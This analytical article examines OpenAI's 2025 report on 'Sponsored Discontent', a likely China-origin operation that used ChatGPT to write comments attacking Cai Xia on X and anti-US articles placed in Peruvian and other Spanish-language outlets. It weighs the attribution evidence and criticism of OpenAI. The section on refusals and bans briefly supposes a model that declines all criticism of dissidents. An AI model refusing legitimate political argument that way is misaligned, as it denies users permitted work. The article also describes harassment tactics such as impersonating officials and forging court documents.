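# Sponsored Discontent: The China-Origin Influence Operation That OpenAI Disrupted in 2025

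## What OpenAI found and how it tied the accounts to China

On 21 February 2025, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed an influence operation that it called "Sponsored Discontent". It had found ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that were used to write short comments in English and long articles in Spanish. The comments attacked Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. Accounts on X posing as Americans and Indians posted them, and they drew almost no response. The articles were about the failings of the United States. Newspapers and news sites in Peru, Mexico, Ecuador and Spain published them, at least one as sponsored content, which a publisher is paid to run. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and described the operation in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025).

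### Influence operations, Spamouflage and OpenAI's reports

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion, and it is covert when the people behind it hide who they are. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses a narrower category, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts are central. The comments about Cai Xia clearly fit that category. The articles fit it less well, because they ran under a person's name on sites the operation did not own, and the byline sometimes named a Chinese company. Attribution means judging who is behind an operation and how confident one can be in that judgement. An investigator may be fairly sure of the country, less sure of the organisation, and have no idea who gave the order.

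OpenAI's main point of comparison was Spamouflage, a long-running covert network of fake accounts that promotes Chinese government positions and attacks Beijing's critics. It first came to light in 2019, according to Fortune (2023), and for years it looked like separate batches of accounts. In August 2023 Meta concluded that the batches were part of one network. Meta took down 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, and found activity on more than 50 platforms and forums, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Meta's security chief, Rosen (2023), ranked it among the largest known covert influence operations in the world.

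Meta based its conclusion largely on the accounts' shared habits. They repeated the same posts and odd headlines, made similar small mistakes, used what looked like automatic translation, and posted in similar patterns. Michigan Public (2023) reported that operators in different parts of China also shared internet infrastructure. Meta also linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, though it named no agency. Ben Nimmo, then at Meta, explained the findings to reporters. By 2025 he was principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, so he had a hand in both attributions.

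OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and describes itself as the first AI lab to do so. Its practical reason is that an email provider or a social network sees only one stage of an operation, whereas the people running it may use a chatbot for several stages at once, from debugging code to writing posts, so an AI company can share what it learns with the others. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) opens with OpenAI's political reason, which is to keep authoritarian regimes from using AI tools to gain power, control their citizens or coerce other states. OpenAI calls the alternative "democratic AI".

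That announcement is dated 21 February. A separate web copy of the case, OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025), is dated 1 February. This looks like a filing convention, because the web copy of a later case, OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025), is dated 1 June, although the full report appeared on 5 June.

### The evidence, piece by piece

OpenAI presented its evidence in a few paragraphs without ranking it, and some of that evidence is much stronger than the rest.

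The users wrote their prompts to the chatbot in Chinese, so they probably knew the language well, but this doesn't show that they were in China. The same report describes a romance scam whose operators seem to have worked mainly in Chinese but whom OpenAI placed in Cambodia.

The accounts were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and the Philippines share the same time, so the hours narrow down the operators' location but don't establish it. They do suggest paid work, since people who attack a dissident as a hobby could do it in the evening. In 2023 Meta had more detailed evidence of this kind about Spamouflage, including, according to The Hill, clear shift patterns and possibly shared offices. In 2025 OpenAI published no breakdown of the hours or count of messages, and it mentioned no network addresses, phone numbers or payment records for these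 accounts. It may have withheld such evidence, as investigators often do to avoid teaching operators how to hide.

The comments also resembled Spamouflage's. They were short, in English, aimed at a known critic of the Party, and posted by accounts with false identities. OpenAI had already reported Spamouflage using its models in May 2024, so it had earlier prompts to compare with. But it said only that the comments were "consistent with" Spamouflage, and a contractor, a rival office or an imitator could also produce comments with a similar target and format. OpenAI cited no evidence here like the shared infrastructure that Meta had found.

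The match between ChatGPT's output and the published articles is much stronger evidence, but it links the users to the newspapers rather than to China. OpenAI compared the text its models had generated with the text on the newspapers' sites and found that the articles often appeared on the day the accounts generated them. The users could not have copied the articles from the web before they were published, so they either dealt with the newspapers or promptly passed the text to someone who did. They also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation, which supports the same conclusion. The users' method does hint at a link to China, because they built the articles by having ChatGPT translate and expand Chinese-language articles that were already public. OpenAI did not list those originals, but someone who reads Chinese could search for them.

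Almost all the publications credited the articles to the same individual, whom OpenAI did not name. This shared byline links the articles across several outlets and countries, independently of ChatGPT's records. Some of the outlets added that this person was the legal representative (in Chinese law, the individual who acts for a company and signs on its behalf) of a firm called Jilin Yousen Culture Communication Co, Ltd. The Reuters report *OpenAI removes users in China, North Korea suspected of malicious activities* (Tong, 2025) described the articles as appearing "under a Chinese company's byline", but in OpenAI's account the byline named a person, and only some outlets mentioned the company.

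The firm is the most specific lead in the case, but searches in English, Spanish and Chinese have found no company record and no later reporting on it or on the person in the byline. OpenAI wrote that it believed the firm to be Chinese and had never before seen it linked to deceptive social media activity. The Chinese name that OpenAI printed, 优森文化有限公司, means only "Yousen Culture Company Limited". It omits "Jilin", the name of a province in north-eastern China, and "Communication", both of which appear in the English version, and this makes the firm harder to trace in a registry. The byline is also weak evidence, because the supplier of an article chooses what byline to ask a newspaper to print. If the firm exists and did the work, it may have done it for a government office, for another client, or on its own initiative in the hope of attracting a client.

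A Chinese origin is still by far the most likely explanation. Otherwise, a Chinese-speaking team outside China but in the same time zone would have to have a grudge against Cai Xia, a habit of working from Chinese articles, and a reason to pose as a company from Jilin. That is possible but strained, so OpenAI's "likely" seems about right.

### Why OpenAI did not call it Spamouflage

OpenAI wrote that if the comments had been the only activity, it might have concluded that the accounts were probably linked to Spamouflage. The Spanish articles made the link less certain, because Spamouflage was known for social media posts, and the only success in Spanish that OpenAI could cite for it was a brief one with Twitter accounts in 2020. Getting long articles into established newspapers takes different skills, since someone has to approach the outlets, supply copy that they will run, and perhaps pay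 them. OpenAI had not seen a Chinese operation do this in Latin America before. It gave the activity a new name and left its relation to Spamouflage open.

Several arrangements would fit the evidence. A Spamouflage team may have branched out, or a commercial firm may have taken on comment-writing as one job and articles as another. In the same report, OpenAI described a single ChatGPT account that wrote for two Iranian operations researchers had always treated as separate, and suggested that one operator might be working for both. Here too, the use of one account doesn't prove that the comments and articles belonged to one operation. It doesn't even prove that one person wrote them, since OpenAI suspected several operators of sharing a login in "Peer Review", a surveillance case in the same report.

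OpenAI linked a set of English tweets to a set of Spanish articles because the same ChatGPT accounts had asked for both. On X, a few obscure accounts disparaged a Chinese academic in English, while a reader in Lima would have seen an article in Spanish about homelessness or fentanyl in American cities. The tweets and articles differed in language, subject, platform and supposed author, and nothing public connected them. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* quotes Nimmo as telling reporters that OpenAI could not have made the connection without seeing how the operators used AI.

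The articles look like part of a covert operation because of their link to the fake accounts, and only OpenAI can see that link. Without it, the comments are a small batch of posts that resemble Spamouflage, and the articles are signed opinion pieces, possibly paid for, from someone who occasionally admitted to representing a Chinese company. Many governments and firms buy such pieces openly.

### "China-origin" and the Chinese state

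OpenAI labelled the operation "likely China-origin". Nimmo used the same words in a post on the day of publication, which the Daily Caller News Foundation later reproduced. The label is a judgement about where the operators were located. OpenAI did not assert that the Chinese state had ordered, paid for or known about the work.

OpenAI has reported signs of links to the Chinese government in other cases, where it had more evidence, but it did not do so for Sponsored Discontent. In the "Sneer Review" case of June 2025, it reported that one user had said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), from October of that year, concerns individuals "apparently linked to PRC government entities". In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused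 to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

The comments' resemblance to Spamouflage is a fair reason to suspect that Chinese police were behind them, but not enough to state it as fact. OpenAI claimed only a resemblance, and Meta tied Spamouflage only to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The argument does not apply to the articles at all.

Some retellings attributed the operation more firmly than OpenAI did. The advocacy group Human Rights in China wrote in *Beijing Exploits Western AI to Wage Global Information Warfare* that OpenAI had caught the Chinese Communist Party itself using ChatGPT. It also said Nimmo had warned that this was the first time an authoritarian state had successfully used Western AI to get into mainstream media. Axios reported a narrower claim from Nimmo, that as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had previously found a Chinese influence operation translating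 long articles into Spanish and publishing them in Latin America. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 939* treats the case as part of "Peer Review" and lists "Chinese state-linked actors" and the Communist Party as the alleged deployers. The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025) calls the operation "a separate Chinese campaign", which could mean that the state ran it or only that it came from China. Bloomberg's report, published in The Star as *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), stayed closest to OpenAI's wording by describing the accounts as "likely linked to China".

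OpenAI is partly to blame for the slide. Its summary presented the two Chinese cases as lessons in how "the P.R.C. or other authoritarian regimes" may use AI against the United States, its allies and the regimes' own people. Readers who see that sentence first are unlikely to notice the care OpenAI took ten pages later.

The Chinese government seems not to have responded to the February report. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2025* (2025) and *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2025* (2025), the transcripts for the first two working days after the report, contain no question or answer about OpenAI. The ministry did reject later OpenAI reports, but its denials did not concern Sponsored Discontent. In June 2025 it told reporters that there was "no basis" for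 OpenAI's claims, according to GDN Online, and in February 2026 the spokeswoman Mao Ning gave much the same answer, according to The Edge Singapore.

### What OpenAI left out

The number of accounts is unclear. OpenAI wrote of banning "a ChatGPT account" in the introduction to its report, but "accounts" in the case study. Tong noted that the company did not give the number of its bans or the period over which they took place. The articles give a rough idea of when the operation was active. One headline concerns Hurricane Helene, which struck the United States in late September 2024, and OpenAI wrote that the articles were most frequent before that year's APEC summit in Peru.

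OpenAI described the prompts but did not quote them, so outsiders cannot judge how much direction the users gave or whether their phrasing hinted at an employer. It also did not say whether it had told the newspapers, although for several other cases in the same report it said it had shared its findings with other companies. An editor in Lima who learned of the matter from OpenAI could have checked the records of who sent the articles and who paid, which are the records most likely to show who was behind them.

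### An interested source

Almost everything known about the case comes from OpenAI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has objected to this kind of dependence in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post from Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The post was prompted by Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), an NPR story about OpenAI's next report. Bender pointed out that the story's only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's threat reports, including the one from February.

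Bender believes such coverage lets OpenAI pose as the defender against a Chinese enemy. American AI companies regularly tell Washington that regulation would give China the advantage, and frequent stories about Chinese villains help them make that argument. Bender thinks these stories also cast Chinese people in general as the enemy.

The coverage also shifts responsibility away from OpenAI, whose product the operators were using. Bender anticipates the defense that the technology is neutral and answers that machine-made text has few legitimate uses. Bender also anticipates the defense that someone else would have supplied the tool, and answers that such systems need enormous amounts of data, computing power and money, and that OpenAI pushed the rest of the field into building them. Bender adds that OpenAI has declined to watermark its text, which keeps the text useful for manipulation. Foreign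 propaganda also draws attention away from harms closer to home, such as fraud by Americans and chatbots that worsen mental health crises.

Bender's last objection is that OpenAI finds these operators by looking through what its users type. OpenAI presents this as a service to the national interest, but it needs no warrant and is not accountable to voters. Chats are written records, often about other people, that a single company holds even after the user has apparently deleted them, though many users treat them as passing conversations.

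Much of this criticism is fair. The Star noted that in the months around the February report, OpenAI was warning American politicians about Chinese-built AI, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2026, CyberScoop wrote about a later OpenAI report on Chinese operations and said the company "is not a neutral party". The first news stories on Sponsored Discontent, from Reuters, Bloomberg, Axios and The New York Times, relied on the report and on Nimmo, and none of them quoted an editor at a newspaper that had run the articles. The objection about surveillance is especially strong here, because only records of what users typed link the tweets to the articles.

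OpenAI has an interest in the story, but outsiders can check some of what it said about the articles. It published nineteen headlines, each with its outlet and country, and named the company. Anyone who reads Spanish can look for the articles, see whether the same name appears above them, and check for the word "patrocinado" (sponsored), which is visible in OpenAI's screenshot of an article on the Peruvian site Wapa. The claims were also specific enough for the newspapers and the company to deny. Readers can establish in this way that the articles ran and who signed them, but not that ChatGPT wrote them or that the same users wrote the comments about Cai Xia. An outsider would have to read the users' chats to confirm that, and such access is what worries Bender.

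## The English comments attacking Cai Xia

### From Party teacher to critic

Cai Xia taught at the Central Party School in Beijing for 15 years, until 2012. The school trains the Communist Party's rising officials in doctrine and Party history. According to The New York Times' *She was a communist party insider in China. Then she denounced Xi*, she often argued in the Chinese press that the Party could lead the country to gradual political reform. When Jiang Zemin opened the Party to more businesspeople and professionals, she promoted the change.

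Cai's doubts began early. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that in the mid-1990s a friend phoned and asked whether she thought communism could really be put into practice, a question nobody had ever asked her. She told The New York Times that she finally lost her faith in 2016, when an environmentalist named Lei Yang died in police custody. The police accused Lei of hiring prostitutes, which Cai believed was a slander meant to dampen public anger at his death.

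By 2019 she was living in the United States. In 2020 a talk circulated online in which she called the Party "a political zombie" and said that China had to abandon the whole system. The school expelled her from the Party that August and cut off her pension. She responded in a post, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China Communist Party Expels, Strips Pension of Professor-Turned-Critic*, that she was "very happy" to be rid of the Party.

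Since then she has often written for people who follow American policy on China. In December 2020, *Foreign Affairs* published "The Party That Failed", her account of her disappointment with Xi Jinping, according to *CHINA-DISSIDENCE*, a note from the Indian research centre CCAS. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published her essay in English and Chinese on how Beijing's leaders see the United States. In *The Weakness of Xi Jinping*, Cai (2022) argued that Xi's hubris and paranoia threaten China's future.

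### How the operators made the comments

Spamouflage had attacked Cai with the same tool several months earlier. OpenAI's *Operation “Spamouflage”* (2024) describes a series of English comments about her from April 2024. One account on X posted the first comment, and ten replies followed, all from accounts that used Spamouflage's text. OpenAI saw no real account join in.

Most of that network's output did not come from AI. The accounts that posted ChatGPT's text about Cai and other subjects posted even more material that people seemed to have written. Some of that material was in unidiomatic English, while ChatGPT's text was smoother. The accounts posted the human-written material both before and after the AI comments.

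According to OpenAI, a Sponsored Discontent operator typically gave ChatGPT one of Cai's tweets or videos, or a media mention of her, and asked for a response. ChatGPT returned a short comment, which one of the supposedly American or Indian accounts on X then posted. OpenAI mostly describes comments in English, but says the operators also generated some in Chinese, as well as images.

Some of the comments disputed Cai's expertise on Taiwan, the internet, and Chinese literature and history. Few Americans or Indians would have strong opinions about her grasp of Chinese literature. The most likely explanation is that the operators asked for a rebuttal of whatever she had just said and gave little thought to who the commenter was supposed to be. This remains an inference without the prompts.

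Other comments accused her of visa irregularities. OpenAI reported no basis for the accusation. It is nastier than the rest because she had said in 2020 that she would probably be detained if she went back to China, so doubts about her right to stay in America affect her safety as well as her reputation.

The accounts that posted the comments typically had few followers and got minimal engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that the material drew a significant response from real people. It showed tweets from four accounts but did not say how many comments there were or give figures for followers, likes or views. OpenAI had reported that on some posts from Spamouflage's 2024 activity, which included the earlier comments about Cai, the only visible views came from its own investigators. It rated that activity 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far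 their content spreads. It did not rate the later comments separately from the Spanish articles, but on their own the comments could hardly have scored above 2.

### What comments can do without readers

The accounts may have kept posting comments with no apparent audience because the comments were meant for Cai herself. If they were posted under her tweets, she may well have seen them even if nobody else did. OpenAI did not say where on X the comments appeared, and Cai does not seem to have discussed them publicly, so whether they reached her is unknown.

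*Smart Asian women are the new targets of CCP global online repression*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, describes an earlier campaign of this kind, conducted in English and Mandarin against women of Asian descent. Some received large amounts of generic abuse, while others received threats tailored to their lives. The comments on Cai that OpenAI reported are much milder. Any public writer has to put up with strangers disagreeing with her, as these commenters did with Cai about Taiwan, although a steady stream of such comments would be wearing.

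Hostile replies can also disrupt a conversation. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found automated accounts filling the replies to Chinese political discussions on X, a platform that many Chinese users join to escape censorship. Such spam can work even if nobody likes it, but there must be enough of it to make the real replies hard to find, and a handful of comments about Cai would be too few.

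The operators may also have been filling a quota. They worked office hours, and a manager can count posts more easily than measure their effect on opinion. Other operations make this plausible. In a case unrelated to China, OpenAI found instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants whose operators used ChatGPT to format data for worksheets and polish their work reports. Nobody has published a target or a report to a superior for the comments about Cai, so the quota remains a guess.

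In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter from February 2026, OpenAI argued that anyone who still measures China's influence operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". That position is convenient for OpenAI, whose reports mostly describe operations that few people noticed. It is also partly right, because harassment can succeed even if only the target sees it. But showing that it succeeded requires evidence of harm to the target, and in Cai's case there is none. She has not gone quiet either. In April 2026 the Institute for China's Democratic Transition (2026) listed her among the contributors to an issue of its journal that was partly about the Cultural Revolution.

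### "Cyber special operations"

The newsletter accompanied a report with the most detailed description so far of how such harassment might be organised. OpenAI had banned one ChatGPT account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. CyberScoop called this person an official, a slightly stronger claim than OpenAI made. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", their term for covert campaigns against the Party's critics at home and abroad.

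OpenAI's February 2026 report connects this user to Spamouflage but not to Sponsored Discontent. The user described a website that exposed the personal details of more than 20 dissidents, and its unusual name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to Spamouflage in 2024. The report mentions Cai once, as "another frequent target of Spamouflage", because OpenAI had found a small batch of accounts on the social network Bluesky that seemed to impersonate her. The user had claimed that the teams set up such accounts to pre-empt dissidents who might move there. So Cai was probably a target of the system the user described, but this doesn't show that the people behind Sponsored Discontent worked for it.

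One of the user's reports claimed that 300 operators in a single province worked on Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user referred to more than 100 tactics. Some resembled what happened to Cai, such as trolling dissidents' posts and spreading negative stories about them, but others were far more aggressive. Operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in America, that their public statements had broken the law, and forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media account removed. Inside China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photos of the posters online.

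Replies could serve the operation even if they drew no audience. The user claimed that operators posted abuse under the tweets of a dissident called Hui Bo, provoked Hui into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints to X about Hui's answers. In November 2025 OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account, but it could not confirm why. OpenAI did not report that the comments on Cai were used this way.

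The user who made these claims was reporting on their own side's work and had good reason to exaggerate it. Other sources support some of the claims. The user described faking the death of the activist Jie Lijian with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. The same year, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass critics in America. OpenAI could not verify the headcount or most of the offline work.

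The claims of success are weaker. The user wrote of dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up, but Hui and two other named targets were still active at the end of November 2025. In one update the user recorded more than 50,000 posts by their unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3 per cent, had received over 300 shares or comments. The figures support the idea that volume was an end in itself, but someone had also counted the shares, so the unit cared at least somewhat whether anybody was reading.

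The closest parallel to the comments on Cai is an X account that OpenAI found while checking the user's claims. In January 2025, the account posted nine replies to a single tweet by Li Ying, the dissident known as Teacher Li, insulting Li and a human rights group. It was then inactive until November, when it began attacking the prime minister of Japan.

### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The attack on Sanae Takaichi began in mid-October 2025, when the user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit her. She was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Under the plan, operators would spread negative comments about her, pose as foreign residents to send Japanese politicians complaints about her immigration policy, stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention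 to American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user returned and asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the operation had gone ahead. The operation had followed the plan closely, except that it no longer included Inner Mongolia. The report also named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI then found the hashtag on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes that matched the plan's themes. None of this material seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

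The campaign failed to attract much attention. No video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views by late November, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. By the user's count, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

The operators also had access to other models. The user's reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot see what they ask it or ban their accounts. Nobody has shown which model, if any, was used for the planning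 that ChatGPT had declined to do.

### What refusals and bans can do

The refusal seems to have delayed the operation by two weeks at most. It may also have left the operators with a badly worded hashtag, though the evidence for this is faint. In November they changed the hashtag to a version with the same meaning in more natural Japanese, and a better adviser might have caught the awkward wording at the start. But they could have made the same mistake with ChatGPT's help, and the removal of 200 accounts surely hurt the operation more.

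A refusal also depends on the user revealing the deception. The plan against Takaichi openly called for fake accounts and fake emails, which gave ChatGPT grounds to refuse. The comments on Cai required no such disclosure, because a request to answer a public figure's tweet about Taiwan looks much like what many ordinary users might ask. The deception came later, when someone posted the answer under a false identity. OpenAI mentioned no refusals in its account of Sponsored Discontent. A cautious model might have hesitated over the visa accusation, but a model that declined to criticise dissidents at all would also refuse legitimate political argument.

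Banning an account involves a trade-off, because OpenAI can lose sight of what the user is doing. If OpenAI had closed the police-linked account on the day of the refusal, it would have missed the status report that revealed the hashtag, and perhaps the whole operation. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Nimmo as saying that the case "revealed a lot" about China's strategy. It was revealing because the user used ChatGPT for paperwork. A banned user can open another account or move to a local model, which OpenAI can't monitor.

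Spamouflage has survived bans by Meta and OpenAI. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026), a report from the research firm Graphika, describes the network spreading doctored flyers in June and July 2026 to disrupt events in the United States and Europe that were critical of the Party.

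## The Spanish articles in Latin American newspapers

### From a Chinese text to a Peruvian website

The operators who attacked Cai Xia on X had far more success with their Spanish articles. For each article, a user asked ChatGPT to translate and expand a public Chinese-language text, and a news site published the result, often on the same day.

ChatGPT had to add sentences of its own to make the articles longer, as well as translate them. Nobody has published a comparison of an article with its Chinese original, so it is unclear how much the model added or whether the additions were accurate. The operators may not have known either. They used ChatGPT to translate references to Spanish receipts, and people who need help with a receipt probably can't check a long article in Spanish.

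Little is known about how the text got from the chatbot to the newspaper. Same-day publication suggests a standing arrangement, since an editor would normally need time to read a submission from an unknown contributor. The text also seems to have changed little before publication. OpenAI described the published articles as "matching" what its models had generated and mentioned no rewording. In an Iranian case in the same report, OpenAI had to compare the meaning of two texts because the operator had apparently reworded ChatGPT's articles before publishing them.

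Some of the headlines look unedited too. Spanish newspapers normally capitalise only the first word of a headline and any proper names. Five of the nineteen headlines that OpenAI listed, all from Peru, capitalise most words, as American headlines often do. One begins "Niebla de Aranceles: La Cortoplacista Política de Trump" ("Fog of Tariffs: Trump's Short-Sighted Policy"). If OpenAI copied the headlines as they appeared, the capitals may be an English convention that ChatGPT carried over and nobody in Lima corrected.

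### The evidence of payment

The best evidence of payment is OpenAI's screenshot of an article on Wapa, a Peruvian lifestyle site, marked "patrocinado" (sponsored). A reader who noticed the word would have known that somebody had paid for it, but not that the people behind the article were also writing for fake accounts on X.

OpenAI did not name the news organisation that issued the receipts. It considered them "consistent with a paid publication" but gave no amounts or dates. The receipts may have been for the Wapa article, in which case both pieces of evidence concern the same payment.

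Payment is clear for one article and only suggested for the others. OpenAI wrote that some of the publications "may have resulted from a financial arrangement". Axios reported more firmly that the articles had appeared "in some cases as sponsored content", although OpenAI had shown only one such case.

The outlets may have published the other articles as opinion pieces without charging for them, or they may have taken money and left off the label. The second would be worse for readers, who couldn't have known they were reading an advertisement.

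Peruvian publishers need the money. Reuters Institute's *Peru* (2026) reports that advertising is moving steadily to digital platforms and that Grupo El Comercio lost more than US$19 million in 2025, five times as much as the year before. An earlier Reuters Institute survey of Peru's media named Grupo El Comercio and Grupo La República as the two largest media groups in a shrinking market. Grupo La República owns several of the outlets that ran the articles. Financial pressure gives it a motive to sell space for them, but isn't evidence that it did.

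### Nineteen headlines in eight outlets

Fourteen of the nineteen articles on OpenAI's list ran in Peru.

| Outlet | Country | Articles | One of the headlines, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| La República | Peru | 6 | The silent screams under the yoke of fentanyl |
| Wapa | Peru | 3 | Destructive competition in US elections |
| El Popular | Peru | 3 | The crazy logic of US sanctions against a Palestinian activist |
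| Líbero | Peru | 2 | The absurd stage of masculinity |
| El Universal | Mexico | 2 | A murderer's luxury: surgery paid for by taxpayers |
| Extra | Ecuador | 1 | The food security problem in American society and its impact on schools |
| Expreso | Ecuador | 1 | The tragedy of the United States: when the truth is covered up |
| El Plural | Spain | 1 | The shadow of violence in Brooklyn |

None of the nineteen headlines mentions China. Many are about hardship and crime in America, including homelessness, drugs and the safety of children. Others concern American elections or foreign policy, such as aid to Ukraine, support for Israel and the weakness of sanctions. According to OpenAI, the operator often presented these problems as signs that America's leaders or society had failed. The Chinese government makes many of the same complaints in its yearly report on human rights in the United States.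 Many Americans make them too, which is partly why the articles could pass as ordinary commentary.

OpenAI found that the articles criticised both main American parties, and the headlines support this. One calls Donald Trump's tariff policy short-sighted. Another attacks American politicians for false statements and conspiracy theories about Hurricane Helene, many of which came from Trump and his allies. The articles on Ukraine and Israel criticised the Biden administration's policies, while publicly funded surgery for prisoners is a common complaint among American conservatives. An operation that wanted one candidate to win is unlikely to have criticised both parties, and few readers in Lima could vote in an American election. The operators more likely wanted to make the United States look like a poor model and an unreliable partner.

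OpenAI did not report that the articles contained false claims, so Axios's description of the campaign as spreading "anti-American disinformation" may be too strong. Fentanyl and homelessness are real problems, and the article on Helene was about other people's falsehoods. The operators concealed that they were involved in the articles and that they were running fake accounts at the same time.

Some of the eight outlets share an owner. EMIS's *Grupo La Republica Publicaciones S.A*, an entry in a business directory, lists La República, Líbero and El Popular as newspapers of one company. Those three ran eleven of the nineteen articles. Wapa appears to be a sister site, though the directory entry does not mention it. If so, a single company in Lima published all fourteen of the Peruvian articles. Ecuador's Extra and Expreso also share a publisher, Gráficos Nacionales of Guayaquil. The operators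 may therefore have dealt with only four companies, or with one intermediary who sold space in all of them. This makes the operation look less impressive than a list of eight outlets in four countries suggests.

The Peruvian company is well established. Media Ownership Monitor's *Gustavo Adolfo Mohme Seminario*, a profile from a project that tracks who owns the press, describes its majority shareholder as a centre-left publisher who led the Inter American Press Association in 2014 and 2015. Mohme's father founded La República and El Popular, and tabloids secretly funded by the government slandered him in the last years of Alberto Fujimori's rule. La República has a fact-checking unit, Verificador. An assessor who reviewed the unit for the International Fact-Checking Network (2021) called the paper one of the largest in Peru.

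Some of the articles may have an innocent explanation, which is that they suited the group's politics. An editor at a centre-left paper might well have wanted a piece on striking hotel workers or on American indifference to a humanitarian crisis. It is harder to see why an editor at Líbero, a sports paper, would have wanted an essay on masculinity or one on the lack of transparency in election speeches. Those two articles look more like copy used to fill space, as sponsored content often is.

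### The weeks before the APEC summit

The articles were most frequent before the APEC summit, which brought the leaders of 21 Pacific Rim economies to Lima on 15 and 16 November 2024. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden both attended. Xi also made a state visit to Peru, during which he and President Dina Boluarte opened the port of Chancay, north of Lima. The Chinese state shipping company COSCO controls the port, and American officials had warned that the Chinese navy might use it. The timing would have suited anyone in China who wanted Peruvians to think less of the United States.

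The APEC summit could explain why the articles were concentrated in Peru, but so could the operators' contacts. If their best contact was at Grupo La República, most of their articles would have appeared in Peru even without the summit. The summit also does little to explain the articles in Ecuador and Spain, which are not members of APEC.

The timing is also ambiguous because the United States elected a president on 5 November, ten days before the leaders met. OpenAI noted that the operators typically worked from current events and breaking news, and the election would have given anyone turning Chinese commentary on America into Spanish more material than usual. At least two of the headlines are about elections, and none mentions APEC, Chancay or Xi. OpenAI gave no publication dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the number of articles peaked just before the summit, peaked just before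 the vote, or held steady through October.

The summit is still a plausible reason the operation chose Peru, but showing that it was the reason would require dates or a client's instructions.

### How new the operation was

Chinese state media have long openly placed material in foreign newspapers. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, pays papers abroad to carry a supplement called China Watch, and the state news agency Xinhua supplies copy to Latin American media under sharing agreements. Readers can usually find the name of the Chinese outlet if they look. This material tends to be about China and its achievements, whereas the Sponsored Discontent headlines are all about America.

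Other arrangements are harder for readers to see. MIT Technology Review's *It’s still a challenge to spot Chinese state media social accounts* (2023) describes how China News Service, another state agency, began courting newspapers for Chinese immigrants in the 1990s. It now often publishes articles jointly with them and invites their executives to a conference in China. One of the agency's subsidiaries developed 36 such news sites across six continents, according to the security firm Nisos. Nisos also found a small network of fake accounts aimed at Latin American countries that shared material from Chinese state-linked news agencies. Like Sponsored Discontent, that network covertly targeted Latin America, but it worked through social media and had no articles in established newspapers.

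Chinese operators have also built news sites of their own. Fortune (2024) called networks of websites posing as legitimate news outlets the "key tactic" of Beijing's overseas propaganda. The best-documented case is probably Paperwall, a network of at least 123 websites that posed as local news outlets in 30 countries, some of them in Latin America. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed Paperwall in February 2024 and traced it to a public-relations firm in Shenzhen. In November 2024 Google grouped four firms, including the Shenzhen firm, under the name GLASSBRIDGE and reported that they ran fake news sites and press-release services carrying pro-Beijing stories. Commercial firms were therefore already doing this kind of work by the time the Spanish articles appeared.

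Shanghai Haixun, one of the GLASSBRIDGE firms, came closest to what OpenAI found. In 2023 the security company Mandiant reported that material linked to Haixun had been placed, through press-release services, on subdomains of real American news outlets. These are side sections of a site that often fill automatically with press releases. An article in La República is more valuable than a place on a subdomain, but both used a real news outlet's name.

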